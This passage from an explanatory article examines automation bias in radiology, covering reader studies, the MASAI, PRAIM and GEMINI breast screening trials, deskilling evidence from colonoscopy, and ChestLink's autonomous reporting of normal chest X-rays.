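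*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared mammogram reading with and without a real program from Lunit. Ten NHS breast screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without the program and again six weeks later with it, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the program missed and 14 cancer-free cases that it wrongly flagged. On the cancers the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when they used it, or from about ten of the 14 to five or six.

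The readers did better on the false alarms with the program, and their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the example of a healthy woman whom six of the ten readers wrongly marked for recall when they worked alone. Only two did so with the program, which had marked three areas on her images with scores of 10 to 35 out of 100. Scores that low may have reassured them. If so, the program's low scores explain both results, since they made the readers less likely to recall healthy women and also women with cancer. The readers may also simply have become more reluctant to recall anyone, since they all did the unaided round first.

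*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that readers searched less when the program failed to highlight the right area. The eye-tracking data support this only weakly. On cancers the program missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with the program and 0.47 without it, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading.

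Experience may protect readers better against false alarms than against misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries on 20 scans, with and without software. When the software raised a false alarm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable dropped from 63% to 23%. Among very experienced readers it stayed at 63%, although each group contributed only 30 such readings. Experts can examine a false mark and reject it, but to catch a miss they have to search the whole image as carefully as they would without the software.

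Software can still make radiologists more accurate overall. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes a 2025 study in which radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI. They spent more time on the areas that the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This helps when the flag is right but could make them more likely to miss a cancer elsewhere. Taib and colleagues designed their test so that the program was wrong on nearly half of the cases. In a clinic where it is wrong far less often, radiologists could find more cancers in total and still miss some that they would have found alone.

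### When the machine reads first

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied double reading with a program as the first reader. One of them works for Hera-MI, the French company that sells the program. The team used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and the program separately marked suspicious areas on all the images. Four other radiologists then reviewed every case with one first reader's marks on the screen. They could accept, reject or add marks, and their decision was final.

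The researchers randomly chose whether the marks came from the program or from a radiologist, and whether to tell the second reader the source. All the marks were plain boxes, so the second reader could not identify the source by their appearance.

Second readers agreed with the first reading 92.8% of the time when it came from a radiologist and 80.3% when it came from the program. The program raised more false alarms than the radiologists (specificity of 71.5%, compared with 84.5%) because the researchers had set its threshold to match the radiologists' average sensitivity of about 84%. The second readers removed enough false alarms to raise specificity to 79.5%.

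Sossavi and colleagues found that, among first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reading came from the program rather than a radiologist. They conclude that radiologists check a program's reading more closely than a colleague's. But the program's mistakes may have been easier to recognise. Second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms on benign macrocalcifications, which are large, usually harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on benign masses.

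Second readers corrected a first reader's error in 84 of 440 cases (19.1%) when they knew who had read first, and in 60 of 440 (13.6%) when they did not. Both figures combine cases read first by the program with cases read first by a radiologist, so they support telling second readers who read first but do not show that the label "AI" in particular made them more careful.

The extra scrutiny did not increase the number of cancers found. Final sensitivity was 85.2% when the program read first and 90.7% when a radiologist did. Second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the program had correctly marked and none that a radiologist had marked. If they had kept those 13, sensitivity with the program would have been about 92%. The dismissed cancers were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, and some appeared alongside false boxes, as in London.

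The second readers were free to add marks, but they also tended to miss the same cancers as the first readers. First readers missed a cancer in 52 of the readings, and the second reader missed it too in 32 of those. The joint-miss formula gives an error correlation of about 0.6, pooled across all pairs. Screening had originally detected all of these cancers, so tumours too small for anyone to see do not inflate this correlation as they do in the English data.

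The test conditions probably made the readers recall more women than they would at work. More than a third of the women had cancer, and the readers had no earlier mammograms to compare. Adjusted to a realistic cancer rate, the results imply 168 recalls per 1,000 women when a radiologist read first and 208 when the program did, both several times the usual number in England.

### Agreement in routine practice

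In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied years of ordinary work by radiologists at a large American health system that uses a program to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Their data cover 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists, including 62,915 from after the software's introduction between 2019 and 2022. When the program detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows the radiologist an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious area.

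Radiologists agreed with 84% of the program's positive readings and 97% of its negative ones. Much of this gap comes from the rarity of clots, although Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative readings more readily. Out of every 1,000 scans, the program alone found a clot in 17 and the radiologist alone in 16. Because the program gave only about 107 positive readings and about 893 negative ones, a similar number of disagreements lowered the agreement rate much more for positive readings. A radiologist who ignored the program and diagnosed clots in a random tenth of patients would still agree with about 90% of its negative readings.

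Radiologists rejected 30% of the program's positive readings in the first year but only 12% by the second. They may have learned from later results that the program was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals may have encouraged agreement to reduce missed diagnoses and possible liability. Their figures do not separate cases where the program influenced radiologists from those where radiologists would have made the same correct judgement without it. They plan to estimate the program's causal effect in later work, using its staggered introduction and the near-random assignment of patients to radiologists.

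Some of the data suggest that radiologists did not blindly accept the program's readings. They diagnosed clots in about 10% of scans both before and after the program arrived, though new false alarms could have offset new misses. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after the scan was open, so radiologists often had a chance to form an opinion first. Their habits also varied widely, and some still rejected about half of the program's positive readings after five years.

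Repeat scans provide a partial check on whether the radiologist or the program was right. When a radiologist had rejected a positive reading and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the program both found a clot on the repeat scan in 31% of cases, and neither did in 65%. Judging from the percentages, this group probably had only about 26 patients. Some clots may also have formed or dissolved between the two scans.

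A hospital could measure the program's influence on radiologists by hiding its reading on a random sample of scans until the radiologist had signed the report. If radiologists agreed with the program more often when they could see its reading, the difference would be due to its influence. The hospital could then follow up the patients to learn whether seeing the reading had made the radiologists' reports more or less accurate.

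### How influence increases shared misses

A radiologist's own results can stay the same while the pair's results get worse. In the earlier example of 1,000 cancers, the software and the radiologist each miss 200, and if their errors are unrelated, 40 cancers are missed by both. If the radiologist instead copies the software's verdict on a random half of the cases and reads the rest alone, the radiologist still misses 200, but the number missed by both rises to 120.

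Of the 200 cancers that the software misses, the radiologist copies its reading on 100 and misses them all. She reads the other 100 alone and misses 20. The number missed by both has tripled, from 40 to 120. Copying helps her with the 800 cancers that the software finds, because she misses none of the 400 where she copies its reading and 80 of the 400 she reads alone. She still misses 200 cancers in total, so her sensitivity remains 80%.

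In the joint-miss formula, m1 and m2 are still 0.2, but r has risen from 0 to 0.5. Because both readers miss the same share of cancers and their errors are otherwise unrelated, r equals the share of cases in which she copies the software. An audit of her sensitivity would not reveal the problem. To notice it, the clinic would have to look separately at the cancers the software missed, as Taib and colleagues did. Their readers missed 29% of those cancers when reading alone and 61% when using the software, about what we would expect if they had copied it 45% of the time.

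### Possible remedies

Clinics could have radiologists record their own reading before they see the software's. This is the most promising remedy because the software cannot have influenced that first reading. If the radiologist then changes her mind, the clinic can see the change and send the case to arbitration.

Reading the images before seeing the AI's output does not stop a radiologist from changing her mind for a bad reason. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents (doctors in training) assessed mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. When they changed a category, the reasons were fairly evenly divided among an overlooked finding that the AI had highlighted, greater trust in the AI than in their own first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, the main reason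 was trust in the AI. Reading first does not prevent unjustified dismissals either. The London arbitrators made them even though they had looked at the images before they saw the program's boxes.

Another proposal is to show readers how often the software is wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. A radiologist who knows the overall error rate still doesn't know which images the software has misread. Sossavi and colleagues gave all their second readers a summary of the program's performance and common failures, and the readers still dismissed 13 cancers the program had found.

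Dratsch suggested to RSNA that software could show the probability of each result, much as Warren and colleagues proposed for arbitration. This would do little to prevent missed cancers, because a program that overlooks a tumour usually gives it a low probability, which may reassure the radiologist.

Clinics could also insert known test cases into the daily work, though the argument for this is indirect. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies how people search images, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers are more likely to miss a disease the rarer it is, and that about 0.4% of North American women have cancer when they are screened. If software missed one cancer in ten, a radiologist would see such a miss about four times in 10,000 mammograms, which is too rarely to keep her alert to them or to show the clinic how well she handles them. Adding old mammograms with cancers that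 the software is known to miss would help with both, although the clinic would have to keep the test cases out of real patients' records and pay for the extra reading time.

Mammogram readers in England already take the PERFORMS test, but it is separate from their daily work with software. Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna, recommends in an editorial quoted by Hall that each institution regularly test its software on images representative of its own patients. Such testing could reveal a decline in the software's performance after an update to the software or the mammography machine, but not whether radiologists had stopped checking the software's work.

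Dratsch told RSNA that making readers take responsibility for their decisions can reduce automation bias, and requiring reasons is meant to do this. If radiologists have to explain themselves only when they overrule the software, agreeing becomes the easier choice. Requiring a short note on what the reader saw, whether or not she agrees, avoids this problem but takes time on thousands of normal images. Fear of liability may also push radiologists to agree with the software, depending on how jurors judge those who overrule it. The residents' answers show that reasons can help a clinic understand why verdicts change. To find out whether giving reasons also makes readers more accurate, researchers would have to compare readers who give reasons with readers who don't.

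### Loss of skill

All these remedies depend on the reader's ability to find the disease without help, which long use of software might weaken. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In August 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced detection software in late 2021. According to Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, their data ran from September 2021 to March 2022.

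The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without the software before and after it arrived at the centres. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points), HMP Global Learning Network reports. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and speculated that doctors had come to rely too much on AI. A comment published with the study, quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025), called it the "first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling.

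The study was observational, a limit its authors stressed, according to Scimex. They accounted for patients' age and sex, but other things may have changed over those months. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of detection skill among endoscopists who had used artificial intelligence software. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres. Among inexperienced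 doctors, this share was 31.9% before the software was introduced, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. Among experienced doctors, it was 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first, although some inexperienced doctors performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the software. But the experienced Norwegians had not found more polyps with the software, so they may never have relied on it much.

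Other studies are more reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection rates did not decline over three years. An accompanying editorial was titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, but Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over three years with or without software. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors trained with software did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors trained conventionally, but they studied only six endoscopists.

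If the Polish result is real, it may reflect reduced effort more than lost ability, which would also explain why a loss might fade. Reduced effort is still a serious problem for patient safety. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that people often expect a human to oversee AI decisions, which could be a problem if the human experts are putting less effort into their own decisions.

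None of these studies tested radiologists. Testing for the same effect in breast screening would take much longer because cancers are found far less often than adenomas. Doctors find adenomas in about a quarter of colonoscopies, whereas English breast screening finds about 8 cancers per 1,000 women. To detect a drop of one-fifth, the size of the Polish decline, a screening service would need its readers to read roughly 40,000 mammograms without software before introducing it and another 40,000 without it afterwards.

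## Sending low-risk mammograms to one radiologist in Sweden

In one arm of MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a large two-arm Swedish trial, software scored the mammograms, and only those with the top score went to a second radiologist. One radiologist alone therefore read most women's mammograms. Trusting software too much does the most harm in this situation, because nobody else will look at the image. The radiologists in that arm still found more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without software. There was no sign that they missed more, but this finding rests on fewer than 200 women.

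### How the trial sorted mammograms

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial's researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to one of the two arms and included 105,915 of them in the analysis. In the control arm, two radiologists read each mammogram without software. In the AI arm, a program called Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, analysed each mammogram first.

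*Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* describes how an earlier version of Transpara worked. One group of algorithms detected suspicious calcifications and masses, a second group assessed each one, and the program combined the results into a score from 1 to 10 for the whole examination. ScreenPoint calibrates the scores so that each covers about a tenth of screening mammograms. A score of 10 therefore means that a mammogram is in the most suspicious tenth, but more than 90% of the women in that group are healthy.

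According to the trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), one radiologist read each mammogram that the program scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that it scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the program's marks on suspicious areas, and they decided whether to recall the woman. They were to recall the highest-scoring 1%, about 530 women, unless the program had obviously raised a false alarm.

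A radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, and the software could not clear or recall anyone by itself. For roughly nine in ten women in the AI arm, one radiologist read the mammogram instead of two, and that radiologist knew the program had given it a lower score.

### The results

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what the radiologists found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, reported the final results, including interval cancers.

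| | AI arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI arm needed 44% fewer readings, close to the maximum possible saving of 50% if one radiologist still reads every image. Radiologists in that arm found 29% more cancers with only seven more false alarms. In London, arbitrators dismissed most of the additional cancers that Google's program flagged. The Swedish radiologists saw their program's marks while forming their own opinions, whereas the London arbitrators reviewed cases that a colleague had already passed. That may explain some of the difference,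 though the programs and populations also differed.

### Why the trial counted interval cancers

Finding more cancers doesn't by itself show that a new way of reading mammograms is safe, because a programme can pick up more slow-growing cancers that would never have made anyone ill while missing some dangerous ones. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are a closer measure of misses because their diagnosis doesn't depend on how the readers judged the mammogram. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, points out in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that interval cancers are typically more aggressive than others.

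Many interval cancers are not misses, but random assignment should have given both arms about the same number of these unavoidable cases. Any real difference between 82 and 93 should therefore come from how the radiologists read the images.

Before the trial began, the investigators decided to accept an interval cancer rate in the AI arm up to 20% higher than in the control arm. Since 93 women in the control arm had interval cancers, that limit corresponds to about 112 women in the AI arm. The observed rate was 12% lower in the AI arm (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is just under the limit of 1.20, so the AI arm met the criterion.

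It passed narrowly. If the AI arm had had 84 interval cancers instead of 82, the upper end of the interval would have been about 1.21, based on a standard approximation that reproduces the published interval. That would have changed the formal result, although the best estimate would still have favoured the AI arm.

The trial's margin, a 20% increase in interval cancers, could also have allowed twice as many visible cancers to be missed. In the English reviews, only about 20% of interval cancers had left any trace on the screening images. If the Swedish share was similar, about 19 of the 93 women with interval cancers in the control arm had a cancer that someone could have seen. A 20% increase in all interval cancers would also be about 19 women.

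The results do not establish that the AI arm had fewer misses. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. If all of the roughly one million women Sweden invites each year attended, that range would mean anything from 700 fewer interval cancers to 280 more. Lund University nonetheless announced the result under the heading "Fewer missed cancer cases", and Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, wrote that AI reduces interval cancers by 12%. Gommers and colleagues themselves claim only that the rate was non-inferior.

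### Why interval cancers are a slow warning

The last women joined the trial in December 2022, their two years of follow-up ended in December 2024, and the results appeared 13 months later. A screening service that relied on interval cancers to detect a fault in its software would face a similar wait while still using the faulty software.

A single clinic might not notice the fault even then. If it screens 20,000 women a year and has the control arm's rate, it should expect about 35 interval cancers from that year's screening. A fault that raised the true rate by 20% would add only seven, and chance alone could easily produce a count from 23 to 47.

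Clinics can monitor faster signals. About a tenth of mammograms should score 10, so a sudden fall to 5% would be noticeable within days. Changes in recall rates take weeks to show, and changes in detection rates take months. All three can show that something has changed, but none measures how many cancers are missed. A program could start missing one type of tumour with little effect on any of them.

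Manufacturers also update their programs faster than researchers can follow women up. MASAI used Transpara 1.7, but by the time the interval cancer results came out, ScreenPoint had version 2.1, which scores mammograms differently. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared the two on Norwegian screening images. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and the newer one to 93.5%, so fewer of these cancers would go to a single reader with the newer version. But the newer version was no better at picking out interval cancers, which radiologists had missed. It gave a score of 10 to 44.5% of them, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

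### What a low score can cost

The Norwegian figures also help show the drawback of having one radiologist read low-risk mammograms, as in Sweden. Suppose 1,000 women have visible cancers, 870 of which score 10. As in the earlier example, suppose each radiologist alone misses 20% of cancers and the errors of two radiologists have a correlation of 0.4, so a pair misses 10.4%.

If two radiologists read every mammogram, they miss 104 cancers. If only the 870 high-scoring cancers have two readers, the pairs miss about 90 of those and the single readers miss 26 of the other 130, for a total of 116, or 12 more. The program's marks can make up for this difference if they help the pairs find about one in seven of the 90 cancers they would have missed.

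A woman whose cancer the program overlooks loses her second reader, and Taib and colleagues' experiment suggests that the low score might also make the remaining reader less likely to find the cancer. If the single readers missed half of the 130 low-scoring cancers, the marks would have to prevent more than half of the pairs' misses to make up for it.

MASAI measured only the net effect of these gains and losses. Its results suggest that the gains were larger, but they don't show how many cancers single readers missed because of a low score. Lång told Allegretto that her team is now running the program on the control arm's mammograms. The team will then be able to compare low-scoring mammograms read by one radiologist who saw the score with similar ones read by two who did not. They are also reviewing the interval cancers to find out which were visible at screening.

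### Where the additional cancers came from

By the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed cancer in 420 women in the AI arm and 355 in the control arm, although random assignment should have given the two arms about the same number of cancers. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI arm, but that arm had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may account for some of the 65 extra diagnoses. The rest are either cancers that the next screening round would have found or overdiagnosis, meaning cancers that would never have caused harm.

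Overdiagnosis would also inflate the AI arm's sensitivity, because each harmless cancer detected counts as a success. With 93 interval cancers, the AI arm's sensitivity would still have been 78%. About two-thirds of the improvement over the control arm therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and a third from having fewer interval cancers.

The investigators reply that most of the additional cancers seem worth finding. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, mainly small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. About half of those were high-grade, the kind most likely to become dangerous, and there was no increase in the lowest grade. A panel writing in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* took the small invasive tumours as a sign of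 benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

Small tumours that have not spread are weak evidence on this question, because an overdiagnosed cancer would look the same. The high-grade cancers are better evidence, and so are the interval cancers if the difference between the arms is real. The AI arm had fewer interval cancers larger than two centimetres (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive only. The next screening round should provide more evidence, because it should find fewer cancers among the women in the AI arm if the software brought diagnoses forward. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the trial's published analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

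### Whether the result would hold elsewhere

MASAI tested one program on one type of mammography machine in one part of Sweden, with experienced radiologists. The radiologists' experience may be the most important of these limits when only one person can catch the program's mistakes, since wrong suggestions misled inexperienced readers more often than experienced ones in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. The interval between screens also matters, because Swedish women return after 18 months to two years, while a woman in England whose cancer a single reader missed would normally wait three years for her next screen.

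Lång told Lund University that the method is simple and effective, that many Swedish regions have already started to use it, and that in principle they only have to connect the software to their existing systems. Easy installation means the method can spread quickly, but it does not show that another program or a less experienced radiologist would do as well.

### Alerting the radiologist in Germany

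A German study called PRAIM covered a much wider range of clinics, with 119 radiologists at 12 sites and machines from five manufacturers. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and the software warned them about cases they might have missed. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two readers used the software with 201,079 for whom neither did. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the Berlin company that makes the software.

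The most useful feature of Vara's program is an alert called the safety net. The radiologist first reads the unmarked mammogram. If she calls it normal but the program rates it highly suspicious, an alert appears with the suspicious area outlined, and she can change her verdict or keep it. This is close to the remedy of having readers record their own opinion before they see the software's result.

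Radiologists saw the alert 2,233 times and changed their verdict 1,077 times. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about one cancer for every 11 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably too strong, because another radiologist also read each mammogram and may have flagged some of the cancers. The radiologists accepted nearly half of the alerts, while the London arbitrators accepted only about a quarter of the program's flags. Vara had set the threshold so high that only 1.5% of mammograms could trigger an alert, which gave radiologists more reason to take each alert seriously.

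The program also tagged about 57% of mammograms as "normal", and radiologists could see the tag in their list of cases before they opened the images. They spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged mammograms and 67 seconds on the others. They found cancer in 13 of every 100,000 tagged women when at least one reader used the software, and in 23 of every 100,000 when neither did. The tag may have made radiologists less careful, but those rates come from only 20 and 25 cancers, and the radiologists who used the software recalled slightly more of the tagged women.

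Overall, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval, 5.7% to 30.8%), while recalls stayed about the same. These figures depend heavily on a statistical correction. Before correction, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the software, and some used it for those tagged normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest. This left the software group with an easier mix of cases. The researchers had to change their planned analysis, and although their checks support the new method, random assignment would have avoided the problem.

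Overdiagnosis is a greater worry in PRAIM than in MASAI because in situ cancers made up about 60% of the increase in detection in PRAIM, compared with 30% in MASAI. The 2025 PRAIM paper did not report results on interval cancers. Those results should also show what happened to the women in the 1,156 cases where a radiologist saw the alert but did not change the initial assessment.

### Seventeen arrangements in Scotland

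The GEMINI study in Aberdeen tested AI software both in live screening and in simulations. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings*, De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) followed 10,889 women who had ordinary double reading in 2023. The readers could not see the software's results. If they did not recall a woman whom the software had flagged, two or three senior readers looked at her mammogram again.

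The senior readers reviewed 1,345 cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that double reading had found. That is one cancer for every 122 reviews, a much lower rate than for the German alerts. Aberdeen's software flagged a larger share of mammograms, and two readers had already found most of the cancers before the review. But nearly two-thirds of the reviews took no more than 30 seconds, often because an earlier mammogram showed that the suspicious area had not changed.

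The researchers used the recorded verdicts to calculate how 17 arrangements would have performed. Two added the senior review at different thresholds, five let the software replace the second reader when its result matched the first reader's, and ten combined both. In the main arrangement, the software replaced the second reader only when its result and the first reader's were both "no recall". The senior readers still reviewed the cases that the software had flagged and the other readers had passed. This arrangement would have found 10.4% more cancers than double reading, with almost the same number of recalls.

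The paper's headline figure is that this arrangement would reduce workload by up to 31%, assuming one person does each senior review. In the live test, two or three people did each review, which would make the reduction 25% or 19%, respectively. The simulation also assumes that first readers would work just as carefully if they knew that no colleague would read the same mammograms after them.

Practical problems reduced the number of women who could benefit. An old coding error kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the software, and the software could not process those of another 1,260. It also flagged more mammograms than it had on earlier images from the same site. An update to the mammography machines may have caused this, and the researchers did not have time to recalibrate the software as its maker had recommended. They do not yet have interval cancer figures, so "all the cancers"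 in their simulations means only those found at screening.

### Adding a check or removing one

| Arrangement | Radiologists or other trained readers when the software sees nothing suspicious | What happens when the software sees something suspicious | Change to the usual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One | Two people read with the software's marks | Removes the second reader for about 90% of women, adds marks |
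| PRAIM | Two | A reader who said "normal" has to reconsider | Adds an alert |
| GEMINI, live test | Two | Senior readers review the case if nobody has recalled the woman | Adds a review |
| GEMINI, main simulation | One, if that reader also sees nothing | Senior readers review the case if nobody has recalled the woman | Removes the second reader for most women, adds a review |

Other researchers are testing software as an additional check. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a German study in which software reads alongside two radiologists. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a French study of software that rechecks mammograms already classed as normal or benign.

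The difference between the German and Swedish arrangements matters most when the software fails. If Vara's program stopped recognising tumours, two radiologists would still read each mammogram in Germany, though the "normal" tags might make both of them hurry. If Transpara failed in the same way under the Swedish rules, nearly every mammogram would score below 10, and only one radiologist, who had just seen a reassuring score, would read the mammogram of nearly every woman with cancer. The clinic would also appear to be saving more work than usual, because fewer mammograms would get a second reading.

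Arrangements that only add a check do little to help a programme short of radiologists; the live review in Aberdeen increased the readers' workload by 6%. GEMINI's combined arrangement is attractive because it uses some of the time saved on routine second readings to review cases where the software and the readers disagree. It would not help a woman whose cancer both the software and her only reader had overlooked, and no one has yet tested it with readers who know they are the only reader.

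## Chest X-rays reported as normal with no radiologist

In the Swedish and Scottish arrangements, at least one person still looks at every mammogram. A program called ChestLink issues reports on some chest X-rays with no human reader, when it classifies the image as normal with high confidence. Radiologists read the rest.

### How ChestLink works and where clinics use it

Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, built ChestLink on an earlier product that looks for 75 abnormalities, such as tuberculosis and oedema (a build-up of fluid). According to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*, ChestLink writes a report if it finds none of these abnormalities and otherwise forwards the image to a radiologist. It makes no diagnoses, and doubtful images also go to people.

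At each new clinic, Oxipit first runs ChestLink on old X-rays, sometimes a couple of years' worth, to estimate how many normal images it could report without a radiologist. Oxipit says this would probably save 15% to 40% of a clinic's daily reporting. Before it was certified, ChestLink had processed more than 500,000 X-rays under supervision in pilot clinics, according to MedImaging's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application reads chest X-rays without radiologist involvement*.

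In 2022, Oxipit's ChestLink received a CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. Sectra, a Swedish imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026 (Sectra, 2026). Sectra says hospitals can use the program to clear normal cases without a radiologist's review, "initially in Europe". In its announcements, Sectra doesn't name any hospital that does this or say how many reports are issued this way, so it is hard to know how common the practice is.

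Some clinics that have chosen Oxipit's software still keep people involved. In June 2025, Norway's Vestre Viken health trust began a pilot in which ChestLink drafts normal reports for radiologists to review. Oxipit (2025) quotes a manager there who hopes to drop the review later. Oxipit describes the version going to a hospital in Limassol, Cyprus, as "semi-autonomous". The city polyclinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, chose ChestLink for preventive health checks. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Kaunas city polyclinic picks ChestLink to speed up preventative health checks*, the program can report on 40% of the clinic's healthy patients.

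Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that autonomous reporting is illegal in the United Kingdom because the regulations on medical radiation require a human operator to sign the report. In the United States, ChestLink would need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration. In November 2026 Sectra said only that it was planning to seek clearance for "selected applications".

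*Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* describes a polyclinic in Singapore that uses a program from Lunit to read chest X-rays. Family doctors there can act at once on an X-ray that the software classifies as normal, and a radiologist still reports on it by the next day. This compromise gives the patient a quick answer and lets the radiologist correct a wrong one within about a day.

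### The first Danish study

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known test of ChestLink, which used X-rays of 1,529 adults from four hospitals in the Copenhagen region, dating from January 2020. Three chest radiologists judged 429 of the X-rays normal and 1,100 abnormal, including 617 with critical findings. The researchers then compared ChestLink's results and the hospitals' original reports with those judgements.

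| | ChestLink | Original radiology reports |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays flagged | 1,090 of 1,100 (99.1%) | 779 of 1,078 (72.3%) |
| Critical X-rays flagged | 616 of 617 (99.8%) | 558 of 597 (93.5%) |
| Normal X-rays called normal | 120 of 429 (28.0%) | 91.8% |

(The reports' totals are smaller because the researchers left out 22 reports that contained too little information.)

ChestLink had an easier task than the radiologists, since it could flag anything doubtful without saying what was wrong. It cleared only 130 images, of which 120 were normal and 10 abnormal. A program that cleared 130 images at random would have flagged about 91.5% of the critical ones, not far below the radiologists' 93.5%. However, that program would have missed about 52 critical X-rays, whereas ChestLink missed one. The software can clearly pick out normal images, but its sensitivity does not show that it reads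 X-rays better than a radiologist.

In Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*, the researchers call the comparison of the AI's sensitivity with that of the reports "not meaningful" because a radiologist also has to avoid false alarms. They add that 190 of the 299 abnormal images described as normal in the reports showed only unremarkable findings, which these hospitals do not routinely report.

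The 130 images that ChestLink cleared matter most for a patient whose report comes from the program alone. Ten of them (8%) showed some abnormality, and one of those showed a critical finding, a faint sign of pneumonia. Plesner nonetheless said in an RSNA news release, quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*, that his team could not find an X-ray on which the program had made "a major mistake".

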